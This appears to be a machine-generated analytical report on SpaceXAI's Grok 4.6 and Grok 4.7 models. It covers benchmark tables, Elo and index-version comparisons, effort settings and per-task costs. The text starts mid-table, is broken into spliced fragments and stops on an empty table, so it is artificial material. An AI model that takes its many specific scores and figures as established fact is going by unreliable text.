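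| Legal Agent Benchmark (Vals AI) | Legal work on client files | 12.9% | 15.8% | 11.7% | 11.3% | 2.5% | – |
| APEX-SWE (Mercor) | Connecting systems and diagnosing faults | 53.6% | 56.4% | 63.7% | 58.8% | 45.8% | 48.0% |
| FrontierCode v1.1 (Cognition) | Code changes that a project would accept | 56.6% | 61.3% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 60.6% | – |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (Datacurve) | Long tasks in code repositories | 54.0% | 65.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 69.0% |
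| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (Harbor) | Hard command-line tasks | 15.7% | 26.0% | 43.5% | 34.1% | 34.6% | – |
| SWE-Marathon v1.1 (Abundant AI) | Software projects that take hours | 29.4% | 31.9% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 48.1% |

Grok 4.6 did best at office work. By the Elo formula, a judge would prefer its work on GDPval-AA to Grok 4.5's about 79% of the time, a large change for a model of the same size. It would beat Opus 5 about 37% of the time. Its 12-point lead over Fable 5 is too small to be meaningful because Artificial Analysis' error margins for the two models overlap. The firm also ranked Grok 4.6 second on a simulation of bank customer service, with 50.7%, just behind Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max.

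Grok 4.6 also took fewer turns than Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase, averaging about 53 per project compared with about 103. A turn is one round of the model reading its history and acting. Artificial Analysis reports 0.5 billion input tokens for Grok 4.6 and 2.0 billion for Opus 5. It calls these averages per task, but they are probably totals for the whole test, because Grok 4.6 can read at most 500,000 tokens in a turn, or less than 27 million in 53 turns.

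The ratio is still informative. If each turn adds *k* tokens to the history that the agent resends, the total input after *N* turns is

k × N(N + 1)/2.

That is 1,431*k* for 53 turns and 5,356*k* for 103, or 3.7 times as much. Taking about half as many turns is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the fourfold difference in input. Grok 4.6 finished with far less input, but Opus 5's work was rated 138 points higher.

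SpaceXAI's launch post makes the results look better than the model card does, because it compares Grok 4.6 with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves out Opus 5. Grok 4.6 leads on three of the post's ten tests: GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase and the Legal Agent Benchmark. If Opus 5 were included, Grok 4.6 would lead only on the Legal Agent Benchmark, which gives an agent credit for a task only if its work meets every criterion. The post also leaves out SWE-Marathon, and it lists Fable 5's FrontierCode score as 63.6%, which the model card lists as Opus 5's.

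CursorBench, the remaining test in the post, warrants more caution than the others. Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% at high effort and 70.8% at xhigh, the best result of any model in the comparison. Cursor, which SpaceX was about to own, ran the test. In July, Cursor had withheld Grok 4.5's score because some of Cursor's code had leaked into the training data. SpaceXAI now lists scores for both models in its card without mentioning the leak. Grok 4.6 probably has the same base model as Grok 4.5, so it matters whether the code leaked into the base model's training data or was added in later training.

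### Long and difficult software tasks

Grok 4.6's weakest result was on SWE-Marathon, whose projects can take several hours and millions of tokens. It completed 31.9%, compared with 50.0% for Opus 5, and the extra training added only 2.5 points to Grok 4.5's score. Every percentage published for this test matches a whole number of successes in 160 attempts. If each model made 160 attempts, Grok 4.6 succeeded 51 times and Grok 4.5 succeeded 47 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opus 5 would have succeeded 80 times, a lead too large to attribute to chance.

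The additional training raised the Terminal-Bench 3.0 score from 15.7% to 26.0%, but Opus 5 scored 43.5%. Artificial Analysis measured 88.4% for Grok 4.6 on the older version 2.1 and found it level with the leading models, but that version had become too easy to separate them. The Intelligence Index apparently still used version 2.1 in August. If so, it understated Opus 5's lead in this kind of work.

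The weak results have no obvious common cause. Length alone can't explain them, since AA-Briefcase also consists of long projects. Grok 4.6 isn't weak at software in general, because it beat GPT-5.6 Sol by more than ten points on APEX-SWE and narrowly on FrontierCode. Strict grading doesn't seem to explain them either, since Grok 4.6 did well on the Legal Agent Benchmark and APEX-Agents, which also require an agent to meet every criterion.

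The most plausible explanation is that Grok 4.6 falls behind on software tasks that are both long and hard, partly because it finishes in few turns. When a judge compares two business reports, the one from a model that stops early may be slightly less polished and still win, but a large program that is 90% finished fails its tests. A model that has learned to finish in few turns would therefore do well at office work and badly on SWE-Marathon. Token counts from SWE-Marathon would help test this idea, but SpaceXAI did not publish them.

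The effort setting probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. SpaceXAI reported Grok 4.6 at high effort on both tests, while rivals ran at max. Moving from high to xhigh raised its DeepSWE score by only 1.1 points, to 67.0%, though it raised its score on EEBench, a test of circuit design, by seven points, to 60.0%.

Grok 4.6 was worse than its predecessor in a few areas. Its accuracy on SpaceXAI's version of DeepSearchQA, which asks questions that take several searches to answer, fell from 85.3% to 81.6%. Its rate of unsupported claims on the company's internal factuality test rose from 0.98% to 1.7%. Both tests measure how well a model finds and reports facts, and none of the reinforcement learning tasks SpaceXAI listed focuses specifically on that.

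### Against Kimi K3

In July Musk said that his 2-trillion-parameter model might exceed Kimi. The smaller Grok 4.6 did so first, scoring one point higher than Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index at the same average cost of $0.84 per task. That is an achievement for a model with little more than half of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, but the lead is too small to show which model is better.

The choice between Grok 4.6 and K3 depends on the task. On GDPval-AA, a judge would prefer Grok 4.6's output about 60% of the time, and it leads by eight points on APEX-SWE. K3 leads by three points on DeepSWE, by four on SpaceXAI's own kernel test and by 16 on SWE-Marathon. K3's weights are also public, while Grok 4.6 is available only as a service.

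### Who could use it

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 first to programmers and office workers. On August 12 it was available in Cursor on every plan, through the company's API (which lets other software use the model) and through resellers such as OpenRouter and Cloudflare. It became the default model in Grok Build and in SpaceXAI's add-ins for Word, PowerPoint and Excel. Most people know Grok through its web and phone apps or inside X, and those versions were to get the model "at a later date".

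GitHub added Grok 4.6 to its Copilot coding assistant within two days, according to Banks (2026), who writes the newsletter The Signal. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* lists August 21 as the release date on Google's platform.

Grok 4.6 had the same list price as Grok 4.5, and a faster variant cost twice as much. Cached input cost $0.50 per million tokens, up from the $0.30 that Artificial Analysis gives for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI had charged $0.50 when Grok 4.5 came out, so it had presumably cut the price before raising it again. For agents, this increase could matter more than the unchanged list price.

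### Had SpaceXAI caught up?

Musk spent the first two hours after the launch promoting the model. 第一财经 counted about ten reposts and reported his claim that Grok 4.6 was objectively number one on intelligence, speed and cost combined. The paper also noted that Grok 4.3 had ranked only 17th on the Intelligence Index in May. Artificial Analysis was more measured, writing that SpaceXAI was back at the frontier alongside OpenAI, "behind only Anthropic".

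On August 13, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* described SpaceX and Meta, which had also just released new models, as back among AI's leading companies after a long time in the second tier. It also quoted John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, who disagreed: "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic." Axios pointed out that the leading labs had stronger models in reserve, some of them too sensitive to release. Sonali Basak, chief investment strategist at iCapital, thought catching up mattered less, because a company can succeed without the best and most expensive model.

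These views conflict less than they seem to, because Musk counts price and speed, Artificial Analysis compares models that customers can buy, and Belton was judging the companies, including their unreleased models. The evidence mostly suggests that Grok 4.6 was as good as OpenAI's best public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was ahead at office work, level on the index and behind on the hardest software tasks. It had not caught up with Anthropic overall. Opus 5 led on the index and on eight of the nine other tests in the table, although Grok 4.6 beat it on three of the model card's four tests of computer-aided design and 3D modeling.

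Independent developers came to similar conclusions. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave twelve models 21 programming tasks in an application built with the web framework Ruby on Rails. Each model attempted each task three times at its default effort. Grok 4.6 succeeded in 52 of 63 runs, one fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 succeeded in 58, and Fable 5 and Kimi K3 in 57 each. Kryukov and Petrov put the noise at five percentage points either way, so Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol effectively tied. K3's eight-point lead over Grok 4.6 is more likely to be real, which is evidence against Grok 4.6 having clearly overtaken K3.

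*SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 and Grok @Bot* (2026), from the AI developer newsletter Latent Space, called Grok 4.6 "arguably the second best knowledge work model in the world". It also reported early Code Arena results that put the model near GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 at web development, one of the specialties SpaceXAI had trained it for. Appwrite's *Grok 4.6* (2026) reported that the model answered 188 of 191 questions correctly in a quiz about Appwrite's software. That placed it second among 24 models, but a test with scores this close to the maximum can hardly distinguish between good models. After a little use in Grok Build, the blogger deepakness wrote in *Grok 4.6 is here* that the model's quality was good but that it was noticeably slower than Grok 4.5.

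Observers also disagreed about why SpaceXAI had advanced so fast. Banks argued that the model alone could not explain how SpaceXAI matched OpenAI only five months after losing its founders. 第一财经 reported that some people in the industry credited the purchase of Cursor, but it warned that this explanation was too simple and also pointed to computing power, data and training methods. The dates support that warning, because SpaceX did not own Cursor until two days after Grok 4.6 came out, and Grok 4.5 had already trained on Cursor's data. The partnership surely helped both models, but the improvement from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 must have come largely from what SpaceXAI changed in between: the longer supplemental run, the new examples and the additional practice.

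## Grok 4.7: the larger model

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21, 40 days after Grok 4.6 and about nine days later than Musk had forecast at the start of the month. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the model has a new, larger base model and went through a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks. The company also trained it to work inside Grok Bot, an assistant that operates in other programs. Token prices did not change, and the context window (the most text the model can take in at once) stayed at 500,000 tokens.

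### A base model of unconfirmed size

In its launch post, SpaceXAI calls the base model "new" and "larger" but gives no parameter count. The figure of 2.1 trillion comes from Musk, and outsiders cannot check it because SpaceXAI offers Grok 4.7 only as a service. The model's price and speed don't indicate its size either, because the company kept both at Grok 4.6's level.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 came from the base model's 600 billion additional parameters, since SpaceXAI changed the reinforcement learning at the same time. Putting the old base model through the new reinforcement learning would separate the two effects. The company may well have done this, but it has not published such a comparison.

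We know even less about the training data. Musk had said that SpaceX data would be added, and in August he called the company's training corpus strong and unique, according to The Standard. SpaceX presumably has engineering records that no rival AI developer could get. But SpaceXAI's launch post doesn't mention SpaceX data, so we don't know whether any was used, or what kind and how much.

If such data helped, the effect would most likely show on engineering tests. On EEBench, the test of circuit design, Grok 4.7 had the best score in the launch table, 64.0%. However, Grok 4.6 had already reached 60.0% at xhigh effort, and practice on circuit problems during reinforcement learning could explain the 4-point gain just as well.

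### Practice on tasks that take hours

SpaceXAI weighted the reinforcement learning towards problems that take many hours. Grok 4.6 had most needed to improve on these, having completed less than a third of the projects in SWE-Marathon.

Training on long tasks takes a lot of compute. A company that can run 10,000 attempts at once collects 240,000 scored attempts a day with one-hour tasks, but only 30,000 with eight-hour tasks. If each attempt gets a single score at the end, the model also learns less per step from the long ones, because the training program has to spread the credit or blame over many more actions.

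Small errors also matter more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any unfixed error ruins the result, it will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it catches and fixes half of its errors, that rises to 61%. Rewarding success on long tasks therefore largely means rewarding a model for checking its work, which SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 does better.

The company also says the model is better at managing long context. An agent's history grows with every step and can outgrow the context window. One remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary. SpaceXAI's documentation recommends it for long agent runs, according to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7: Same Price as Grok 4.6, Higher Cost per Task* (2026). A bad summary can omit a failed attempt that the agent needs to remember, so a model has to learn what to keep.

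Compaction also saves money because all prices double for requests above 200,000 tokens. Rereading 300,000 tokens of cached history costs 30 cents at each step, while rereading a 50,000-token summary costs 2.5 cents.

SpaceXAI also trained Grok 4.7 for Grok Bot. By November the assistant could pass work between agents in the chat program Slack and draft emails, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026). A model trained in a particular harness learns which tools the harness offers and how to call them. SpaceXAI says this training made Grok 4.7 better at conversation and general office work, but it published no scores comparing versions trained with and without Grok Bot.

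Such training could make a model dependent on its maker's software, as Grok 4.5 may have been. Reassuringly, Grok 4.7 scored 71.0% on DeepSWE 1.1, which uses a neutral harness. That is slightly higher than the score of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's successor to Fable 5.

### The launch results

The scores below come from the launch post. Grok 4.7 ran at xhigh effort, except on DeepSWE, where it ran at high. Grok 4.6 ran at high and the two competing models at max.

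| Test | What it covers | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEBench | Circuit design | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work on client files | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long tasks in code repositories | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| CursorBench 4.0 | Longer-running coding tasks | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
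| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks that take hours | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects, Elo | 1657 | 1546 | 1487 | 1678 |
| GDPval | Office work from many occupations, Elo | 1695 | 1605 | – | 1735 |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 leads the table only in circuit design and legal work. On the legal test, it scored almost three times as high as Fable 5.1 but still failed four tasks in five. The rivals' scores on this test are hard to interpret. Fable 5 scored 11.3% in August, so Fable 5.1 apparently did worse than its predecessor. Because the grading is all-or-nothing, one recurring mistake can lower a score a lot.

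Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, advised law teams to plan for about five runs per success, at 81,000 output tokens each. The output tokens for five runs would cost about $2.50. But the advice assumes that every run has the same chance of success. If the model reliably completes one task in five but never the other four, rerunning a failed task adds cost without producing a success. Someone also has to check which runs succeeded.

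The Terminal-Bench 4.0 result is the best evidence that the new training worked. Grok 4.7 scored 38.0%, nearly double Grok 4.6's score and 0.7 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* lists 66 tasks in version 4.1 of the test. On a test of that size, 0.7 points is less than half a task, so Grok 4.7 and Sol are effectively tied. Fable 5.1's 20-point lead would be about 13 tasks, which is unlikely to be luck.

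CursorBench changed more between versions 3.2 and 4.0 than the scores suggest. In August, Grok 4.6 had the best result in SpaceXAI's comparison on version 3.2, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it fell slightly behind Sol on version 4.0, which has longer tasks that did not suit it. The Cursor code that leaked into Grok 4.5's training data may also have inflated the earlier scores, an advantage the new tasks would have removed. Either way, Grok 4.7's 46.3% is more credible than Grok 4.6's old lead, and there is little reason to suspect the test of favoring Anthropic, since SpaceX owns Cursor.

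SpaceXAI also says that Grok 4.7 is "at the frontier in price-performance" on CursorBench, meaning that no other model in the comparison is both better and cheaper. This is a modest claim, because the cheapest model always meets that condition regardless of its score, as does the best model regardless of its price.

xAI again chose convenient rivals for comparison. Opus 5, which had led most tests in August, appears in the CursorBench chart but not in the table of results. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, appears only in charts for office work and circuit design. Astra was rated 1542 on GDPval, so by the Elo formula a judge would prefer Grok 4.7's work about 71% of the time. That is a success for Grok, but Astra did much better on broader measures, as its place on the Intelligence Index later confirmed.

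Grok 4.7 was more cautious on factual questions than Grok 4.5 had been in July. Cross reports that Artificial Analysis measured its accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 47% and its hallucination rate at 29%. Out of 100 questions, that means the model answered 47 correctly, got about 15 wrong and declined 38.

Grok 4.5 gave 52 right answers and 26 wrong ones, so it was right on 67% of the questions it attempted, compared with 75% for Grok 4.7. The larger model's lower accuracy doesn't mean it has less knowledge, because it would presumably have got some of the declined questions right. It gave five fewer right answers and about ten fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right one does good.

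### Better than Grok 4.6 in every way?

In July, Musk said Grok 4.7 would be better than Grok 4.6 "in every way", and it did better on every test in the launch post. The two models ran at different effort settings on most of these tests, which favored Grok 4.7, but on DeepSWE both ran at high effort and Grok 4.7 scored almost six points higher. It also closed about half of the gap between Grok 4.6 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench and CursorBench, and 60% of it on HealthBench.

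In August, Musk had made the simpler claim that Grok 4.7 was "significantly better than 4.6" (Newsquawk, *SpaceX (SPCX) CEO Musk says Grok 4.7 is significantly better than 4.6*). The results support this. A judge would prefer Grok 4.7's office projects to Grok 4.6's about 65% of the time, and the Terminal-Bench gain is far too large to be noise.

The "every way" claim is harder to establish, partly because SpaceXAI chose the tests. The post has no score for SWE-Marathon, where Grok 4.6 had done worst against its rivals, or for DeepSearchQA, where Grok 4.6 had done worse than Grok 4.5. Grok 4.7 accepts images as well as text, but *Grok 4.7 Handled 20% of Cyber Week AI Orders* (Voss, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI had published no new image-understanding scores. The clearest exception is cost, where Grok 4.7 is worse.

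### Slower to serve, but not slower to use

In July, Musk expected the larger model to be "slightly slower to serve", but SpaceXAI says that it serves Grok 4.7 at the same speed as Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.6 at 78 output tokens per second at xhigh effort. Customers therefore saw no slowdown, although the larger model itself may still be slower to serve, as Musk expected.

A company can keep a larger model from running slower by using more chips. Each chip holds a share of the model's weights, and all the chips read their shares at the same time. If a model has 40% more weights and the company spreads them over 40% more chips, each chip reads as much as before, and a step takes only a little longer because the chips also have to exchange results. The company could also serve fewer users per group of chips. Both methods cost money, which SpaceXAI would have had to absorb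 because the token price did not change. It has not disclosed how it kept the speed up.

The fast variant of Grok 4.7 generates text twice as fast and costs twice as much, which is further evidence that speed is partly a business decision. Digital Matters reports that the variant is available only in Cursor and Grok Build.

On July 18, Musk forecast that the larger model would be about as fast as the smaller one, which was a better speed forecast than his later one. SpaceXAI went further at launch and advertised Grok 4.7 as "twice as fast" as comparable models, but it did not name those models or give their speeds.

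### More tokens per task

Digital Matters, using measurements from Artificial Analysis, reports that Grok 4.7 wrote roughly double the number of tokens that Grok 4.6 needed for the same tasks. Musk's claim of "even better token efficiency" was therefore wrong. An average task on the Intelligence Index cost about $3.74 with Grok 4.7 at its highest effort setting, compared with $1.86 with Grok 4.6 at the default setting. With both at the default setting, Grok 4.7 cost roughly $2.73 per task, about 47% more than Grok 4.6.

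Since the token prices are identical, the difference in cost must come from the model writing more, rereading more, or making more of the long requests that cost double. Any of these would be expected from a model that SpaceXAI trained to keep going for hours and check its results. Reinforcement learning rewards success, and unless the developer also penalizes length, a model will learn to use extra tokens wherever they raise its chance of success even slightly.

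Using more tokens per task is not necessarily wasteful. For example, a model might solve 60 of 100 tasks using 10,000 tokens on each, then, after more training, solve 80 using 14,000 on each. Its token use would rise by 40% per task but only 5% per solved task, from about 16,700 to 17,500.

Measured by tokens per solved task, the value of Grok 4.7's extra tokens depends on the work. If its output doubled on every test, the tokens per solved task would have hardly changed on Terminal-Bench, where its success rate also nearly doubled. They would have risen by more than 80% on DeepSWE, where the success rate rose by only a tenth. A customer whose tasks Grok 4.6 already handled well would mostly be paying for longer answers, and might do better to run Grok 4.7 at a lower effort setting.

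The extra tokens also take time. Artificial Analysis later measured Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort writing for 12.5 minutes per index task, or about 58,500 tokens at 78 tokens per second. A model that wrote twice as much at the same speed would need 25 minutes. Musk had expected each token to take slightly longer and each task to need fewer tokens, but customers got the same speed and more tokens per task.

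Costs, like scores, are comparable only within one version of the index. Grok 4.6 cost $0.84 per task when it came out in August and $1.86 on the version that Digital Matters used in late September, although its token prices had not changed. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) had added AA-Briefcase, which involves long projects and thousands of files, and dropped a science quiz that had become too easy. Comparing Grok 4.7's $3.74 with the August figure would therefore exaggerate the increase, making it appear more than fourfold.

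### The forecast that it would beat every model

Musk's boldest claim was his August forecast that Grok 4.7 would surpass all existing models. The forecast was wrong even if it covered only the models that were public at the time. Grok 4.7 scored 71.0% on DeepSWE v1.1, while Opus 5 had scored 74.0% in August and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% in SpaceXAI's own launch table. Sol also beat Grok 4.7 on clinical reasoning by almost four points.

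Grok 4.7 came close to Opus 5 in office work. Opus 5 had led Grok 4.6 by 96 Elo points on GDPval-AA and 138 on AA-Briefcase, and Grok 4.7 improved on Grok 4.6 by 90 and 111 points. The comparison is rough because the tests had changed versions, but if the old gaps still held, Grok 4.7 trailed Opus 5 by about 6 points on the first test and 27 on the second. On the legal benchmark, where Opus 5 had scored 11.7%, Grok 4.7 beat all of August's leading models.

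Grok 4.7 faced stronger competition by the time it came out. SpaceXAI's August comparisons did not include Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, and both were available for comparison by September 21. It would be unfair to judge Musk's forecast about "existing" models against these two, but he also made a prediction about future models. The Standard reports that he thought Anthropic might soon release better models but doubted that any rival would beat Grok 4.7 at practical engineering work.

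That prediction held up in circuit design, where Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 by almost eight points, but not in software, where Fable 5.1 led by more than five points on CursorBench and by 20 on Terminal-Bench. On launch day, Musk himself ranked Grok 4.7 third for agentic coding, which fits the results much better than the prediction that it would surpass every model.

His July 18 remark that the model "might be able to exceed Kimi" was the safer prediction. Grok 4.6 had already scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index, and Grok 4.7 was clearly stronger. On DeepSWE, K3 led Grok 4.6 by three points in August but trailed Grok 4.7 by two. Grok 4.7 has no published SWE-Marathon score, so it is uncertain whether it closed K3's 16-point lead on that benchmark.

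### Its standing by December 2026

Grok 4.7 soon had newer rivals. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and its GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Grok 4.7 ranked seventh at best. Moonshot, the company Musk had hoped in July to overtake, also had a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46.

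Version 5 is harder to prepare for than its predecessors because 60% of it is based on test questions or answers that developers have not seen. It also gives science a quarter of the weight and drops GDPval-AA, one of the tests on which Grok did better. Both changes could affect Grok's position relative to its rivals, even if the rivals had not improved.

In August, Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's best public model. By December 1, it scored 31 on version 5.0.2 of the index at xhigh effort, below the median of 44 for comparable models. By then, Artificial Analysis also listed it as deprecated and recommended Grok 4.7 instead.

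SpaceXAI had not yet released a successor to Grok 4.7. On November 10 Musk said that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He said development had taken a long time partly because the company had rewritten its software, replacing JAX and SGLang, two widely used tools for training and running models, with its own systems in C and C++. At the end of November Big Hat Group described Grok 4.8 as still in beta testing, with no public price, test results or release date.

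There is little evidence of how much people use Grok 4.7, although it is easy to get. Digital Matters reports that GitHub Copilot has the model switched on by default for most organizations, while in Microsoft 365 Copilot an administrator has to enable Grok first.

The only usage figure comes from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud. Voss cites Forter data showing that Grok agents handled 20% of the online orders that AI agents placed or drove during Cyber Week, the sales period around Thanksgiving. The article's headline credits Grok 4.7, but the figure covers Grok agents in general, and Voss does not break it down by model.

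## Comparing the three models on equal terms

In SpaceXAI's launch table, Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 by 11 points in circuit design, but 7 of those points came from the effort setting. Other published gaps between the three models also reflect both real improvement and changes in the tests, the rating scales or the amount of computing. Many of these gaps can be corrected using figures published elsewhere.

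### Matching the effort settings

SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.7 at a higher setting than Grok 4.6 on every test but DeepSWE. For EEBench, the circuit design test, the Grok 4.6 model card also gives an xhigh score of 60.0%. Compared with that score, Grok 4.7's gain shrinks to 4 points.

The card specifies the "V1 core corpus" of EEBench, while the launch post does not name a version. Both almost certainly report results from the same version, because the scores for Grok 4.6 at high and for GPT-5.6 Sol match to the decimal.

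The table shows the five tests that have scores for both Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 at the same setting. The later scores for Grok 4.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5*, except those for EEBench and DeepSWE.

| Test | Grok 4.5 (high) | Grok 4.6 (high) | Grok 4.6 (xhigh) | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEBench | 50.9% | 53.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% (xhigh) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 54.0% | 65.2% | 67.0% | 71.0% (high) |
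| GDPval-AA v2.1, Elo | 1388 | 1605 | 1661 | 1695 (xhigh) |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, Elo | 1276 | 1546 | 1538 | 1657 (xhigh) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10.6% | 20.3% | 17.2% | 38.0% (xhigh) |

Grok 4.7's lead over Grok 4.6 shrinks the most on GDPval, a test of office work, from 90 Elo points to 34. At that gap, a judge would prefer Grok 4.7's work about 55% of the time, rather than 63%. SpaceXAI calls the test only "GDPval", but the version is probably GDPval-AA v2.1, because the launch post cites version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis introduced at the same time.

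On AA-Briefcase, the lead grows slightly, from 111 points to 119. On DeepSWE, both models already ran at the high setting, and the gap is 5.8 points. The gap would be 5.1 points using the model card's score of 65.9% for Grok 4.6, so differences of less than a point on this test mean little.

The Terminal-Bench row combines results from two testers. SpaceXAI published the 20.3% and 38.0%, while Artificial Analysis measured 17.2% for Grok 4.6 at xhigh. Their scores for other models also differ. In its announcement of index version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-5.6 Sol 39.9% and Fable 5.1 52.0%, compared with 37.3% and 57.9% in SpaceXAI's table. These differences are much smaller than Grok 4.7's lead of about 20 points over Grok 4.6, so the effort setting does not explain that lead.

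Higher effort raised Grok 4.6's scores by seven points on EEBench and 56 on GDPval, but only 1.1 on DeepSWE, 0.9 on CursorBench 3.2 and 0.6 on CADBench, a test of computer-aided design. On AutomationBench-AA, the simulated office test, the score rose from 66.7% to 67.0%. Three launch results, on CursorBench 4.0, the legal benchmark and HealthBench, have no matched score, and because the effect of effort varies so much between tests, we can't adjust them by subtracting a standard amount. If the effect on CursorBench 4.0 were as small as on version 3.2, most of Grok 4.7's 5.9-point gain there would remain.

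Grok 4.5's highest setting was high, so the most even comparison with Grok 4.6 is also at high. At that setting, Grok 4.6 scores 2.1 points higher on EEBench. Using Grok 4.6's best score instead gives a gain of 9.1 points. The larger gain is still relevant to a customer who wants the best available result, because Grok 4.6 added the xhigh setting.

### What changed in the Intelligence Index

Grok 4.5's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 54 to 56 in about a month, and Grok 4.6's score later fell from 61 to 31. The scores changed because Artificial Analysis repeatedly revised the index during these months, not because the models changed.

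| Version | Introduced | Main changes | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 16 | More weight on agent tasks | 54 | – |
| 4.1.1 | August 6 | New graders, corrected banking test | 56 | 61 |
| 4.2 | September 4 | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in, GPQA Diamond out | – | – |
| 4.3 to 4.3.2 | September | Harder terminal and office tests, then new judges and Elo scales | about 39 (calculated) | about 44 (calculated) |
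| 5.0 to 5.0.2 | October 27 | New coding and science tests, GDPval-AA out | – | 31 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of its index three weeks before Grok 4.5 came out. It released a minor update, version 4.1.1, on August 6, which it said brought "a slight increase in scores". The update replaced the models that grade several tests and corrected errors in the bank customer service simulation. Grok 4.5 scored 33% on that simulation in July and is listed at 42.1% on the firm's later page. If the simulation's weight was at least 11%, that nine-point rise alone would have added a point to the index. Grok 4.6's five-point lead in August is fair in this respect, because both scores are from version 4.1.1.

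In September, Artificial Analysis replaced tests in its index that the best models had nearly mastered. Grok 4.6 scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, the science quiz that the firm removed, and 17.2% on GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents. Each 10% of the index's weight that moves from GPQA Diamond to GDP.pdf lowers the model's index score by 7.6 points. The switch from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, lowered it by another 7.1 points, because the model scored 88.0% on the old version and 17.2% on the new one.

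The published weights can be used to check how much of the drop from 61 to 31 comes from the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis lists them for version 5.0.1, which has the same nine tests as 5.0.2, apart from small revisions. Grok 4.6 scores 51.9% on AA-Briefcase, after conversion from Elo, which adds 7.8 points at a weight of 15%. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, has the same weight, but Grok 4.6 scores 2.9% on it and gains only 0.4 points. All the components add up to 30.9, which rounds to the published 31.

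The same calculation with version 4.3's weights gives about 44 for Grok 4.6, assuming Elo scores were converted the same way. It gives about 39 for Grok 4.5, using July's figures for factual knowledge because the firm's later page has none. Grok 4.6 therefore still leads by five points, as it did in August, on a much harder set of tests, although its later scores are at xhigh.

Grok 4.6's score did fall more than its rivals' scores. In August it was level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 61, but Sol scored 47 on version 4.3, about three points more than the calculated score for Grok 4.6. Two of the new tests explain this gap. Sol's lead of almost 23 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 added 2.3 points to its lead on the index, and its lead of 11 points on GDP.pdf, where Artificial Analysis measured 28.2% for Sol, added another 1.1. Opus 5 and Fable 5 each lost 12 points between August and version 4.3, while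 Grok 4.6 lost about 17.

### Elo ratings on a new scale

Artificial Analysis changed the GDPval scale between August, when Grok 4.6 had a rating of 1753, and September, when Grok 4.7 had 1695. The two ratings therefore can't be compared directly, and Grok 4.7 was the better model despite its lower number.

An Elo scale needs a fixed reference point. In June the firm set the performance of human experts on GDPval-AA at 1000. From version 2.1 it instead sets the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Changing the reference shifts every rating by the same amount, so the differences between models stay the same.

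The firm also changed how it calculates ratings, which can alter the differences. The new method, called Crowd-BT, allows for unreliable judges. Suppose one model's work is better in 80% of comparisons, but the judge picks the wrong side 10% of the time. The better model then wins

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the comparisons. The ordinary Elo formula turns 74% into a gap of 182 points, while a win rate of 80% corresponds to 241. A method that corrects for the judge's errors therefore produces larger gaps from the same votes.

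August's comparison of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 still holds because the gaps between them barely changed. At high effort, Grok 4.5's GDPval rating fell from 1526 in August to 1388 and Grok 4.6's fell from 1753 to 1605, which reduced Grok 4.6's lead from 227 points to 217. On AA-Briefcase, Grok 4.5 fell from 1313 to 1276 and Grok 4.6 fell from 1577 to 1546, which increased the lead from 264 points to 270.

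### Why tasks cost more at the same token prices

The three models have the same list price per token, but the cost of an average index task rose with each release. It also rose when the index changed, as the two entries for Grok 4.6 at high effort show.

| Model and effort | Index version | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
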